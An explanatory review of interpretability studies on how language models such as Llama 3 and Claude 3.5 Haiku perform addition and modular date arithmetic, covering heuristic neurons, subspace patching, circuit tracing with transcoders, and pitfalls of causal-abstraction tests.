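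The model still solved about two-thirds of the problems that fit the heuristic. The researchers say this is because some neurons don't fire for every problem their heuristic covers, and because each problem also relies on other heuristics, which still promote the right answer.

In the other experiment, the researchers used each problem's numbers and correct answer to work out which heuristics should apply, then removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed as many neurons matching heuristics that did not apply. Similar experiments on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J gave the same result.

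These experiments are good evidence that different problems depend on different neurons and that the labels help to predict which ones. But the model could still be using a rule such as addition by angles. In the small networks that Yip and colleagues studied, one formula described a whole layer, but each neuron covered its own part of the circle and fired only for some inputs. Removing the neurons that fire for a particular sum would reduce accuracy most on that sum in those networks too.

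### Wrong answers and the course of training

To find out why Llama 3 8B sometimes fails, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that it solved with 50 that it did not. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the failed problems than to the solved ones, which suggests that the failures were not due to a shortage of relevant heuristics. But together, the heuristic neurons raised the score of the right answer slightly less on the failed problems. The researchers conclude that the neurons exist but promote the answer too weakly.

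This is only a partial explanation. The difference was small, and a model outputs the token with the highest score, so the contributions to the wrong answer matter as much as those to the right one. A total for the right answer alone cannot show whether the heuristics gave a neighbouring number a slightly higher score or failed altogether.

The researchers also studied published copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in training, from step 23,000, the earliest copy that did reasonably well at arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000. The final model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually. In the earlier copies, the heuristic neurons that would remain in the final model accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero in every copy studied, so the heuristics were already essential in the earliest one.

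Nikankin and colleagues therefore found no sign that a rule gradually replaced memorised answers, as it had in the small networks of Nanda and colleagues. But such a change could have happened before step 23,000. Even the final Pythia model gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, so its development may be weak evidence of how a model learns to add reliably.

The researchers conclude that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", rather than by using a robust algorithm or memorising whole problems. The heuristics are memorised rules, each too crude to give the answer alone, that the model combines. The evidence against memorising whole problems is strong, because the same few thousand neurons serve tens of thousands of problems and respond to patterns that many problems share. The evidence against an algorithm is weaker. The model's errors show that its method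 is imperfect, but an algorithm that combined a last digit with a noisy size estimate would also make mistakes. The researchers add that models which read numbers digit by digit may work differently.

### The same sums in symbols, words and code

All these problems had the same bare format. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tests whether three Llama 3 models use the same neurons when the problem appears in a story or as Python code. It ranks neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer in each format, then keeps those that appear on all three lists. In Llama 3 8B, this leaves 784 neurons for addition. The lists overlap most when they contain only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the most important neurons are also the most widely shared. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroys the model's performance, while removing as many random ones has little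 effect.

In one experiment, the researchers looked for problems that the model solved as code or as a story but got wrong in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one and changed nothing else. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. It also corrected about 90% of the failed divisions when the activations came from a story. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none of the errors.

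This shows that the activations have much the same meaning in different formats, since a pattern that leads to 158 after a story also leads to 158 after bare symbols. The repairs only partly support the study's further conclusion that the failures come from the state of the shared neurons and not from separate circuits for each format. The successful run had already found the answer, so the copied activations may simply carry that answer into the failed run. If the failed run had gone wrong earlier, for example because attention copied a number badly, the new activations would hide the mistake without showing where it arose. Copying activations from a different problem would be a useful check, since the model should then give that problem's answer. The study describes such a control but discusses only the results for random neurons.

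The researchers then applied the classification procedure to the shared neurons separately in each format. The table gives the share of neurons that received the same types in all three formats. It also gives the average overlap between pairs of formats, which is the number of types they have in common divided by the number found in either. The chance values come from shuffling the labels among the neurons.

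| Operation | Exactly the same types | By chance | Average overlap | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.49 | 0.18 |

The exact-match rate averages only 30.6%, although *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* describes the neurons' roles as consistent across formats. In the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters, the rate falls to 7.9% for subtraction and 6.0% for division.

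Part of the disagreement may come from the method. A neuron often has several types, and one extra label prevents an exact match. Because the threshold is 60%, a neuron can also lose a label over a small difference in score, such as 61% in symbols and 59% in code. The neuron's output weights are the same in every format, so it always promotes the same numbers, and only the problems that make it fire can change.

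But the comparison is also lenient, because it groups the labels into broad families such as "result range" and ignores the specific range. A neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 in symbols and from 250 to 300 in code would count as perfectly stable. Even the 30.6% may therefore include neurons whose exact roles differ.

The results support the claim that the formats share neurons, which have related functions in each, but not the stronger claim that each neuron has a fixed role. Anyone who labels a neuron using bare sums should check that the label also applies to word problems before editing the neuron or using it for monitoring in that format.

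### Categories chosen by people

Researchers defined the heuristic types by looking at plots and naming the patterns they recognised. A procedure that searches for ranges, remainders and digit patterns can find only those, even if the model's computation is organised in some other way. For example, it might label a neuron "results from 150 to 180" when the neuron's activation actually follows a smooth wave that peaks near 165.

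Nikankin and colleagues accept this objection. They write that interpretability researchers often impose human abstractions on models, as their own definitions do, and that a method for finding the abstractions without human bias would be an improvement. They also suggest that the 9% of neurons without a type may belong to the bag of heuristics, in patterns that people don't recognise. This makes the theory hard to refute, because even neurons that fit no type may be part of the bag. The ablations are a better defence, because the labels, whatever their origin, predicted which problems the model would do worse on when the neurons were removed.

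In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons without choosing the categories in advance. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million passages of text, estimated which neurons most influenced each prediction, and grouped those that were often influential together. One group, with eight neurons in layers 18 and 19, performs addition. Given the text "43 active cases (40 at the border and", the model normally continues with "three", but without these neurons "four" becomes more likely than "three". Another group, with 42 neurons, handles multiplication in plain arithmetic, prime factors and conversions from kilometres to miles.

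The eight neurons are also sufficient on a range of addition prompts, meaning that the prediction hardly changes when Shilov and colleagues remove nearly all the other neurons in the same layers. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 3,200 neurons of Nikankin and colleagues, who restricted 16 layers at once, because Shilov and colleagues leave the feedforward layers that contain none of the eight neurons intact.

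The grouping shows that a search without arithmetic categories can find neurons for arithmetic. The search was not completely neutral, since the researchers added 500,000 prompts for behaviours they already expected to depend on few neurons. The grouping also identifies which neurons work together but not what each one detects, so it cannot confirm that ranges and remainders are the right descriptions.

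Shilov and colleagues studied a group of six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". In the group's layers, they kept only these neurons and a few constantly active ones, then measured how far the predictions moved from the original ones. The distance was 0.06 with all six neurons and 4.56 with none of them. Removing any single neuron, even the one that was strongest on its own, left the distance between 0.06 and 0.07, while removing a particular set of three raised it to 2.20. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, by contrast, removing one neuron raised the distance from 0.05 to 7.37. The results for the vowel group show that a neuron can contribute to an answer and still have almost no effect when it alone is removed, so rankings that patch neurons individually may overlook some of those that do the arithmetic.

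## Two calculations traced from question to answer

Ablating neurons shows which ones matter for a sum, but not how the calculation runs from start to finish. In two studies, researchers tried to follow a whole calculation, one for questions about months in Llama 3.1 8B and the other for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The Llama researchers guessed the steps and tested their guess by patching. The Claude researchers replaced the model's feedforward layers with units that are easier to interpret, then looked for the steps among those units.

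### Learning which part of a vector to patch

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, and plain sums of numbers up to 100. Llama represents months on a circle, but the researchers conclude that to answer the August question, it adds 6 and 8 and converts 14 to February instead of moving around that circle.

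Llama's mistakes are already evidence against the idea that it finds the answer by moving around a circle. It answered every question correctly when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but only 55% correctly when the sum was larger and the answer fell in a later year. On a circle, the step from December to January is like any other, so the method should work equally well in both cases.

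To find where the calculation happens, the researchers used a method called distributed alignment search, which learns the part of a vector to patch. Take the questions "two months after April" and "six months after October". Suppose one part of the vector at the last token holds the starting month. If we copy only this part from the second question into the first, the model should answer December, two months after October. Copying the whole vector would bring the "six" along too. The method copies only what lies in a small subspace:

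$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o).$$

Here $h_o$ is the vector from the original question and $h_c$ is the vector from the other question. The matrix $R$ has $k$ perpendicular columns of length 1, so $R^{\top}h$ gives $k$ coordinates of $h$. The formula replaces these coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts $R$, but not Llama's weights, until patched questions get the intended answers.

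Feucht and colleagues trained separate subspaces for the starting item, the offset and the answer, before and after the feedforward layer in each of Llama's layers. They used at most 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and sums, out of 4,096. The table shows how often patching gave the intended answer around the feedforward layer in layer 18:

| Task | Starting item, before the layer | Offset, before the layer | Answer, after the layer |
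|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The success rate for patching the starting month was about 80 points lower after the layer than before it. This suggests that the feedforward layer receives the month and the offset separately and combines them. In plain sums, the two numbers were already harder to separate before the layer, so earlier layers may have begun to combine them.

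The high scores are less impressive than they look, because the search has many ways to succeed and uses the intended answers to choose the subspace. The researchers kept only the weekday questions that Llama answered correctly, about 70 in all, so the test pairs were mostly new combinations of questions already used in training. A more convincing test would apply the subspaces to a task they were not trained on.

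### Fourteen before February

Feucht and colleagues ran this test by patching between plain sums and questions about months. They trained an answer subspace for each task separately, then combined the two subspaces for each patch.

In one direction, the researchers copied activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months. If Llama answers such questions by adding numbers, it should then output "February", whatever the original question was. At layer 18, patching from sums produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, this was about as often as Llama answers month questions correctly without patching.

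In the other direction, they copied the layer's output from "six months after August" into a plain sum, which should make Llama answer 14 (8 + 6). Llama gave the predicted number, or one exactly 100 too high, such as 114, in more than 60% of cases. It never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the patches made Llama output different numbers for them. This is the best evidence that the layer's output represents an ordinary sum, because 3 and 15 would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

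The answers that were 100 too high also fit a code made of circles. If the longest period is 100 or less, 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. The researchers suggest that Llama doesn't need to represent the hundreds here because the sums in these questions are always small.

Patching also showed where many of Llama's mistakes occurred. For example, Llama failed on "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 and the answer is June. When the researchers copied activations from month questions that Llama had answered wrongly into plain sums, the correct sum appeared in 63% of cases. In these cases, Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

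Feucht and colleagues did not study how Llama does this conversion. Linear probes detected a circle for the answer at the last token only from about layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. Accuracy fell from 100% for sums up to 12 to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. Llama did even worse when asked for the remainder explicitly, as in "(a + b) mod 12". A small table with weak entries for large sums could produce this pattern, and seems more likely than a general rule for remainders. Llama may therefore answer the question about August by computing the sum and then looking up the answer.

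The evidence for weekdays is less consistent. Patching worked best with Monday counted as 5, but another experiment worked best with Monday as 2. The researchers say they do not understand how Llama numbers the days.

### Steering with probes trained on sums

The patching experiments show that the tasks share a representation of the sum. To find out what form it takes, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums to read the sine and cosine of $a+b$ for every period from 1 to 150. At layer 18, the clearest short periods were 2, 5, 10 and 20, and longer ones were readable but less distinct. They chose 50 and 100 to represent the longer periods, partly because these fit base 10. The same probes showed circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 on questions about months, which were not in their training data.

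The researchers then used the probes to change Llama's answers. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. To steer the model towards a sum of $n' = 6$, and so towards June, they changed the readings on each circle of period $T$ to

$$\alpha\, r_T\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T}\right),$$

where $r_T$ is the original distance from the circle's centre. With $\alpha = 1$, the point would move around the circle without changing its distance from the centre. The reported experiments use $\alpha = 10$, which puts the point ten times as far out.

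On average across questions, steering made the intended month, day, hour or number more likely, but it was less reliable for individual questions. It worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". The month targets ran only from 1 to 12, so the experiment did not test the conversion of 14 to February.

The direction of the push clearly matters, because a push that was only disruptive would not favour the correct month out of twelve. But such a large push may affect later layers in ways that normal activity does not. Feucht and colleagues say the large factor suggests that these circles alone may not fully override later computation. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, calls the explanation "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

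### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

Next, the researchers looked for the neurons that write the sum. If $v_i$ is a neuron's value, then

$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R^{\top} v_i\rVert}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

measures how much of it lies in the answer subspace for plain sums. A score of 1 means all of it. With 16 dimensions out of 4,096, a random vector would score about 0.06. Only 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons, or 0.2%, scored above 0.4, a threshold that the researchers chose by eye. The same threshold picked out 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. Apart from one neuron for hours, all of these were among the 28.

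The table shows how Llama's accuracy changed when the researchers kept only these neurons in layer 18, set them to zero, or reversed the signs of their activations. The three calendar and clock tasks use offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
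| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |

Removing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The feedforward neurons in every other layer stayed intact, so the 28 neurons do not answer these questions alone. Llama also has other ways to get some sums right, since it still answered 24% correctly without the 28 neurons.

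The neurons also matter when the question is worded differently, though less consistently. For a question about the time of a flight, accuracy was 39.5% in the unchanged model and 23.0% without the 28 neurons. When only these neurons were kept in layer 18, accuracy was 20.3%, so other neurons in the layer must contribute to this version of the task.

The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum's position on its own circle. In the period-5 group, each neuron's activation repeats whenever the sum grows by 5. The neuron adds its value as an arrow in the plane of the period-5 circle, with a length set by the activation. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, and the arrows together point to the position for 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The period-10 neurons compute the last digit, which is also 2.

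### How the gate and up readings combine two inputs

Many of the 28 neurons use their gate and up readings for different parts of the question. In neuron 8887, which belongs to the period-5 group, the gate reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00. The up reading is high when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, such as 6 or 11 hours. The product of the two readings is large when both conditions hold, so the neuron responds to a combination of starting hour and offset.

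Feucht and colleagues call this a *split* pattern and found it in 17 of the 28 neurons for questions about hours. They count a neuron as split if each reading overlaps at least 50% more with one input than with the other. Both readings could favour the same input under this criterion, so fewer than 17 neurons may have readings that favour different inputs. The other neurons have *mixed* patterns, in which both readings respond to both inputs. For plain sums, all 28 neurons are mixed, perhaps because the two numbers are already partly combined when they reach the layer.

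Split neurons resemble both of the designs that theory suggests. A product of two cosines, one for each input, is a term in the formula for adding angles. A gate that opens for multiples of 5 also resembles one that selects a row of a table, with the up reading supplying the entry for each offset. On a circle with only five positions, the two descriptions are nearly the same. A cosine that peaks at 0 is 1 there, 0.31 at the two neighbouring positions and negative at the other two. SiLU shrinks the negative values, so the gate looks much like a row selector.

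Two neurons make up the period-2 group. Neuron 10297 fires when one input is even and the other is odd, which makes the sum odd. Neuron 1712 responds most strongly when both inputs are even. Their values point in almost exactly the same direction, but neuron 1712 always has a negative activation. It therefore subtracts what neuron 10297 adds, which separates odd sums from even ones.

When the researchers set only these two neurons to zero, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The circle of period 100 could in principle identify any sum below 100, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, compared with 180 degrees on the circle of period 2. The parity neurons therefore help separate the answer from its neighbours without helping to estimate its size.

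### Why the findings differ from those for GPT-2-XL

These results seem to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' earlier claim that feedforward layers mainly estimate a sum's size while attention finds its remainders. In Llama, 28 neurons in one feedforward layer write circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, and removing them makes the model get most sums wrong.

One likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues' filters may show which components pass a remainder to the answer scores rather than which compute it. Llama's layer 18 is more than a dozen layers from the end, so a similar filter there might leave its circles largely intact.

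The models also differ. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on the sums they tested, and its feedforward layers lack the gates that make adding angles easier. But gates cannot be the whole explanation, because Kantamneni and Tegmark found that feedforward layers without gates also help build the code for the sum in GPT-J.

The findings for Llama are partly compatible with the earlier claim. The groups with periods of 20, 50 and 100 carry information about size, and the list of 28 neurons probably leaves out others that do. When the researchers kept only those 28, most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues did not measure how much of the size estimate comes from feedforward layers as a whole, and they studied only one model. Applying the filters to Llama, or subspace patching to GPT-2-XL, would help separate the effect of the method from that of the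 model.

### A replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Feucht and colleagues knew which quantities to look for, but Anthropic's researchers wanted a method that could reveal steps they had not guessed. They describe it in two papers from March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and applies it to addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a wider range of tasks.

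The technique replaces the feedforward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates their outputs. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active at a typical token.

The imitation is imperfect, with an average reconstruction error of about 22% in Claude. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing part back as error terms, which they cannot interpret. They also reuse the original model's attention pattern. With these changes, the replacement gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt.

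With these parts fixed, the effect of one feature on another is easy to calculate. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, it contributes

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

to the input of a later feature $t$, where $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths between them. All the contributions to $t$, including those from tokens and error terms, add up to its input. The researchers draw the features and contributions as a graph, remove the less important ones and group similar features by hand. Finally, they change features inside the original model to check whether its behaviour matches the graph.

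### Two paths to 95

Addition makes it easier to label features, because researchers can record each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. This helped even with features they thought they understood. For example, based on ordinary text, they had thought one feature detected any sum ending in 5. The full set of sums showed that it responds only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

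For 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the approximate size and another for the last digit:

| Stage | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One of the numbers | Add something near 57 | Add a number ending in 9 |
| Both numbers | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Features for sums ending in 95, helped by others of intermediate precision, combine the paths and promote the answer. Nothing in the graph carries a 1 from the units to the tens, although Claude describes carrying when asked to explain its method.

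To test the paths, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of one group of features at a time in the original model. Reversing the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit path but mostly spared the size path. Claude then answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for approximate size disrupted the size path but mostly spared the last-digit path. When they reversed the features for "6 plus 9", Claude's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, as we would expect if it still had a fairly good size estimate.

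These results are good evidence that the two paths are largely separate, but they do not confirm every detail. Reversing the features for the 9 in 59 changed the answer to 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would give a last digit of 2, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns. Lindsey and colleagues also note that some effects on other features follow automatically from how they make the change, so they regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

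### Why lookup features appear

Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle row of the table *lookup table* features, because each links a combination of inputs to a property of the sum. For example, the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 directly promotes answers ending in 5. Together, these features resemble a table of digit sums, where each entry applies to many addition problems.

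Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason why such features appear. A transcoder feature, like a plain neuron, applies its nonlinear function to a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If $z(a,b)$ is the total before the nonlinear function, then

$$z(1,4) + z(2,3) = z(1,3) + z(2,4),$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose a feature fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both make 5. Both terms on the left are then above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too, and the feature also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A single step therefore cannot produce a feature that fires for all sums of 5 and no others. The network first needs narrower features for particular combinations, and a second step can then group those with the same result.

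The rule does not apply to gated neurons. Suppose a neuron's gate reading is positive when the first number is 1 and negative when it is 2, and its up reading is positive when the second number is 4 and negative when it is 3. SiLU gives small negative outputs for negative inputs, so the product is positive for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 and negative for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. This may be why Feucht and colleagues found neurons in Llama that combine two inputs and write a position on the sum's circle in a single layer.

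A transcoder's features follow the rule whatever kind of layer it imitates. A transcoder trained on Llama's layer 18 would probably need features for particular combinations of digits, even if the layer itself multiplied waves. Ameisen and colleagues believe that Claude's neurons follow the rule too. If they do, Claude also needs some intermediate step, but that step need not consist of the same entries.

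### The same features in citations and longer calculations

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. In the graph for this date, Lindsey and colleagues found five features that also appear in the simple sums, along with others that represent when the journal was founded. When they replaced the features for 6 plus 9 with those for 9 plus 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the same addition features produce the date.

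The feature also responds in a table of astronomical measurements. One measurement starts at minute 6, and the earlier ones each lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so Claude predicts that it will end at minute 45. In such cases the model must first work out that it should add and which numbers to use. The graphs do not show how it does this.

An addition can also be one step in a longer calculation. Given the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Claude correctly continues with 27. Its features for 4 + 5 normally promote 9 as the answer, but here other features that respond to the form of the expression help later features use 9 as an input to the multiplication.

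This reuse is evidence that the model does not keep a separate table for each kind of problem. A model that had only memorised bare sums would not be expected to use the same features for the dates of journal articles. Because the features are shared, changing one to correct a sum could also alter a date.

### What the replacement can hide

Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes. The graphs don't show how attention patterns form, because the method copies those patterns from the original model. The replacement model also becomes less accurate over several steps. When the researchers ran the replacement for a smaller 18-layer model without correcting its errors, its top prediction matched the original model's only half the time on text that excluded the easiest predictions.

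A more basic problem is that a transcoder can produce the right output in a different way from the layer it imitates. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a layer that computes absolute values using two ReLU neurons for each number. A transcoder trained on random inputs found the same two units. When one particular input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder also developed a feature that recognised this input and produced its answer, a lookup entry that did not exist in the original layer.

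The entry appears because transcoder training rewards using few active features, and one dedicated feature can replace several general ones on a common input. A sum as common as 2 + 2 could therefore get its own feature even if the model computes it by a rule. This explanation is less likely for the feature for 6 and 9, because that feature is active on many different sums and in several kinds of text, and Claude's answers change when researchers alter it.

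The lookup features may also divide up a continuous code. Olah notes that many separate features can approximate a single multidimensional representation, such as a circle. Ten features, one for each last digit, might then be ten positions on the circle of period 10. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as versions of the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose, in which the model adds numbers using several circles at once. They also found features that do not fit this description, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, and they do not claim that theirs is the simplest way to divide up the calculation.

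Transcoders can also make a calculation look shorter than it is. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small logical model whose steps are known. Because each feature can write to many later layers, the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step paths that gave the same output. In a real model, this could make a calculation with intermediate results look like a direct lookup. The graph for 36 + 59 does contain intermediate results, but Claude may compute others that the graph leaves out.

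## Whether experiments can separate lookup from computation

Claude's features for pairs of digits look like entries in a table, and Llama's 28 neurons write positions on circles, but we could redescribe either finding in the other's terms. Google DeepMind's interpretability team notes in a 2023 series of posts on how models recall facts that, over a finite set of inputs, we can replace any neuron with a list of its activation on each input. The list is exact even for a network that generalises perfectly. For example, a list of activations on every test image would correctly describe a neuron that detects vertical edges in an image classifier, but "fires for vertical edges" is shorter and also covers images not on the list. Experiments therefore can't rule out a table as a description of a layer, but they can show that a rule predicts something the table leaves open.

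### Five tests and what each account predicts

The table compares a layer that stores whole sums with one that applies a rule.

| Test | If the layer stores whole sums | If the layer applies a rule | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen pairs of numbers | It fails or gives the answer to a similar sum | It answers correctly | Overlapping entries also cover near neighbours |
| Other tasks and formats | Sums, dates and code each need their own entries | The same neurons serve all of them | Several tasks can share one table |
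| Intermediate quantities | Changing a carry or a running total has no systematic effect | Later steps follow the changed value | The intervention may create the effect |
| Compressibility | No description of the weights is much shorter than the list of answers | A few regularities explain all the answers | A short description may exist that nobody has found |
| Errors | Mistakes follow gaps in the training text | Mistakes follow the steps of the rule | Rare numbers may also have poor vectors |

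These predictions are for a table of whole sums. A table of last digits, used as one step in a longer calculation, would behave like the rule in almost every row. Most positive results therefore rule out a table of a certain size but not smaller ones.

The compressibility test has to be applied to a network's weights as well as its answers, because the answers of any correct adder compress to the formula $a+b$, however it produces them. Yip and colleagues provide the best positive example, an error bound for a small network that follows from a few regularities in its weights. The closest equivalent for a language model is Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for the inputs of GPT-J's neurons, but it is approximate and has no guaranteed error bound.

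### A memoriser that scores 100%

A test can also favour the computational account by mistake. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) applied a Fourier filter to a predictor they had built as a pure memoriser. The task was addition modulo 113, and 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs were training pairs. The memoriser gives the right answer a score of 1 and all others 0 for each training pair, and gives every answer 0 for the 8,939 unseen pairs. It breaks ties by picking the smallest number, so it gets about 0.88% of the unseen pairs right, the same as guessing.

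The filter treats each score as a function of the two numbers and breaks it down into waves. It keeps the overall average and the waves that depend only on the sum $a+b$, and removes the rest. After filtering, the memoriser answered every unseen pair correctly on all five random splits of the pairs.

The improvement comes from the filter. Keeping only these waves is the same as replacing the scores $h(a,b)$ with their average over all pairs that have the same sum:

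$$(Ph)(a,b) = \frac{1}{113}\sum_{t=0}^{112} h(a+t,\; b-t),$$

where the numbers wrap around at 113. The answer is 17 for 113 different pairs, including 8 + 9 and 60 + 70, and about 34 of them are typically training pairs. Suppose 60 + 70 is not. The memoriser has no entry for it, but the filter averages in the 34 entries for other pairs whose answer is 17. The score of 17 rises to 34/113, or 0.30, while every other answer stays at 0. The filter has supplied the knowledge of which questions share an answer, and this is what a memoriser lacks.

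The same filter could easily mislead someone studying a real network. Early in one training run, the network got only 0.30% of unseen pairs right, but Janati and colleagues measured 95.14% accuracy after filtering. Without the control, a researcher could reasonably conclude that the network had already learned the rule but its outputs did not show it.

Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss, which keeps only five frequencies, is open to a similar objection. If the memoriser weights its entries to make up for answers that are rarer in the training set, keeping even a single frequency gives 100% accuracy. In Nanda and colleagues' network, however, restricted loss stayed high during memorisation, so the filter alone did not produce a good score. Their excluded loss is less open to this objection. When Janati and colleagues removed all the waves that depend on the sum, the memoriser kept every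 training answer and so still got 30% of all pairs right. Trained networks fell below 2%, so even their answers to training pairs depended on those waves.

Two other tests separate the memoriser from a network that generalises. The first applies the filter but averages only over other unseen pairs. For the memoriser, those values are all zeros, while five networks that had learned to generalise still scored at least 98%. The second trains a linear decoder on the network's internal vectors for training pairs, then applies it to unseen pairs. The decoder scored at most 1.12% on networks that had only memorised and at least 99.4% on healthy networks that generalised. Zhou and colleagues' filter for GPT-2-XL also avoids the problem, because it processes the scores for each question separately.

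### How much a successful intervention proves

Changing an intermediate quantity is the most direct test of a rule. The theory behind such tests is *causal abstraction*, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. We need a translation $\tau$ from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. For every permitted intervention $i$ on the network $N$, with its counterpart $\omega(i)$ on the algorithm $A$, the results must agree:

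$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)}).$$

In the August example, turning the network's 14 into a 15 must have the same result as writing 15 into the algorithm.

Whether a network meets this definition depends on which translations we allow. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. A different system could have one unit that checks the left pair and another that produces the final answer directly from all four objects. Nothing in this system checks the right pair, but the left check and the final answer together determine whether the right pair matches, so a translation can label that combination "right pair matches". The system then counts as implementing the obvious algorithm, even if the unit for the final answer is a lookup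 table over all four objects.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that the problem is general. If the translation can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under fairly weak conditions. The main conditions are that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to every output. They also trained flexible translations on Pythia models for sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The interventions worked perfectly even in models with random weights, which can't do the task.

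They acknowledge that the proof depends on an extreme form of overfitting. When the test sentences used names that were missing from training, the translations no longer worked well. Linear translations also came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. These results suggest two safeguards, keeping the translation simple and testing it on new material. Feucht and colleagues did both when they patched between plain sums and questions about months. They used small linear subspaces and did not train them to match across the two tasks.

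Linear translations can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens with two directions. Suppose the activations are $(1, 0)$ for prompt A and $(-1, 0)$ for prompt B, and later layers read only the second coordinate. The first coordinate distinguishes the prompts but has no effect, while the second could change the output but is the same for both. Copying A's position along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ into B gives

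$$(-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1) = (0,1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. The model used neither coordinate to tell A from B, although the change makes it look as if the patch had replaced a feature that the model uses for this.

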